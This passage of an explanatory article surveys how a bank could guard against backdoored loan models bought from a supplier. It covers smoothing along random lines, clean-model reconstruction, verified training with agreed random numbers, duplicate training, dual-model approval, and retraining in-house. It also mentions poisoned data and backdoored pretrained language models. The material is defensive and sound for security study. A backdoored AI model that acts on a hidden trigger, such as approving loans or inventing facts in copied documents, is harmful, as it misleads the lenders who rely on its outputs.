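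Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do something similar with a model that predicts a number. Suppose a customer has used a trigger and the model puts her risk of default at 1 per cent. The bank picks two random points on a straight line that starts at her application, and scores those with the model instead. The model gives 16 per cent at distance 2 and 12 per cent at distance 4. If risk changes at a constant rate along the line, her own risk is 20 per cent. The bank repeats this along many lines and takes the median of the estimates.

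The paper gives a way to choose the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random ordinary application and therefore almost never contains the trigger. The bank needs only black-box access, and its only assumption about the trigger is that it is rare among ordinary applications.

Its assumptions about lending are much more demanding. The true risk has to be close to a linear function of the fields, and applications have to be spread evenly over their possible range. Errors also grow with the number of fields. To guarantee a result within $\delta$ of the right answer for $n$ fields, the basic version needs a model that is within $\delta/(20n)$ on nearly all applications. With 20 fields, a guarantee of 4 percentage points needs a model accurate to 0.01 points, and no credit model is that accurate. An improved version reduces this growth somewhat, provided the noise in the true outcomes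 is harmless.

Another method in the paper builds a complete clean model. It works when the correct answers come from something like a shallow decision tree and the supplier's model is rarely wrong. With 64 yes-or-no inputs, the tree can be up to six questions deep, and the supplier's model can be wrong only about 0.02 per cent of the time, up to a constant factor. By comparison, the loan models that Pleiter and colleagues trained were wrong about a third of the time.

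Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and show that no such method can work for every possible population. The idea is promising but not yet very useful to a lender.

### Controlling how the model is trained

A bank can also require the supplier to prove that it trained the model as agreed. Cryptographic methods let the bank check such a proof with much less work than repeating the training. But the random-number backdoor passes a check of the algorithm and the data, because the supplier uses both as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore say that the proof must also cover the random numbers. The bank can supply them, the supplier can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

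Providing the random numbers also prevents a dishonest supplier from training twenty models honestly and delivering the one with the most convenient accidental trigger, because the agreed data, code and random numbers produce only one model. The supplier can still search that model for a trigger.

Verified training assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like, but it assumes that the backdoor would come from cheating during training. Poisoned records or a backdoored pretrained model would therefore go undetected. Producing the proof also takes considerably more work than the training. The method suits a bank that is only renting computing power. If the bank is paying for expertise, the supplier chooses the training procedure, so the bank has no agreed procedure to check against.

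Duplicate training is a cruder alternative. The bank gives two suppliers the same data, code and random numbers, and compares the weights they return. The weights should match if both suppliers use the same hardware and settings. This method assumes that the suppliers do not collude, and it also misses poisoned data.

If the suppliers use different methods, the weights will not match, but the bank can still compare the models' decisions, as with the second model described earlier. It can approve an application automatically only when both models approve it, and send any that only one model approves to its staff. If a customer had bought a trigger for one model, the staff would then usually see her application before she received any money.

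Finally, the bank can train the model itself. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a defender with good data can always discard the supplier's model and train a new one, so removing a backdoor is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than retraining. Retraining is quick for loan records, because an ordinary computer can train a set of decision trees on a few hundred thousand loans in minutes. A bank that uses its own repayment data and trusted software no longer has to trust a model supplier, though it still has to trust its own staff.

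Few banks could train a language model from scratch, and fine-tuning a downloaded one may leave its backdoor in place. A bank that needs to read letters could use the language model only to copy facts, such as employers and dates, into fixed fields, and have a separate model, trained by the bank, make the decision. A backdoor could still cause the language model to add a job that isn't in the letter, but a clerk can check the copied facts against the letter, which is much easier than judging whether a backdoor has changed a score.
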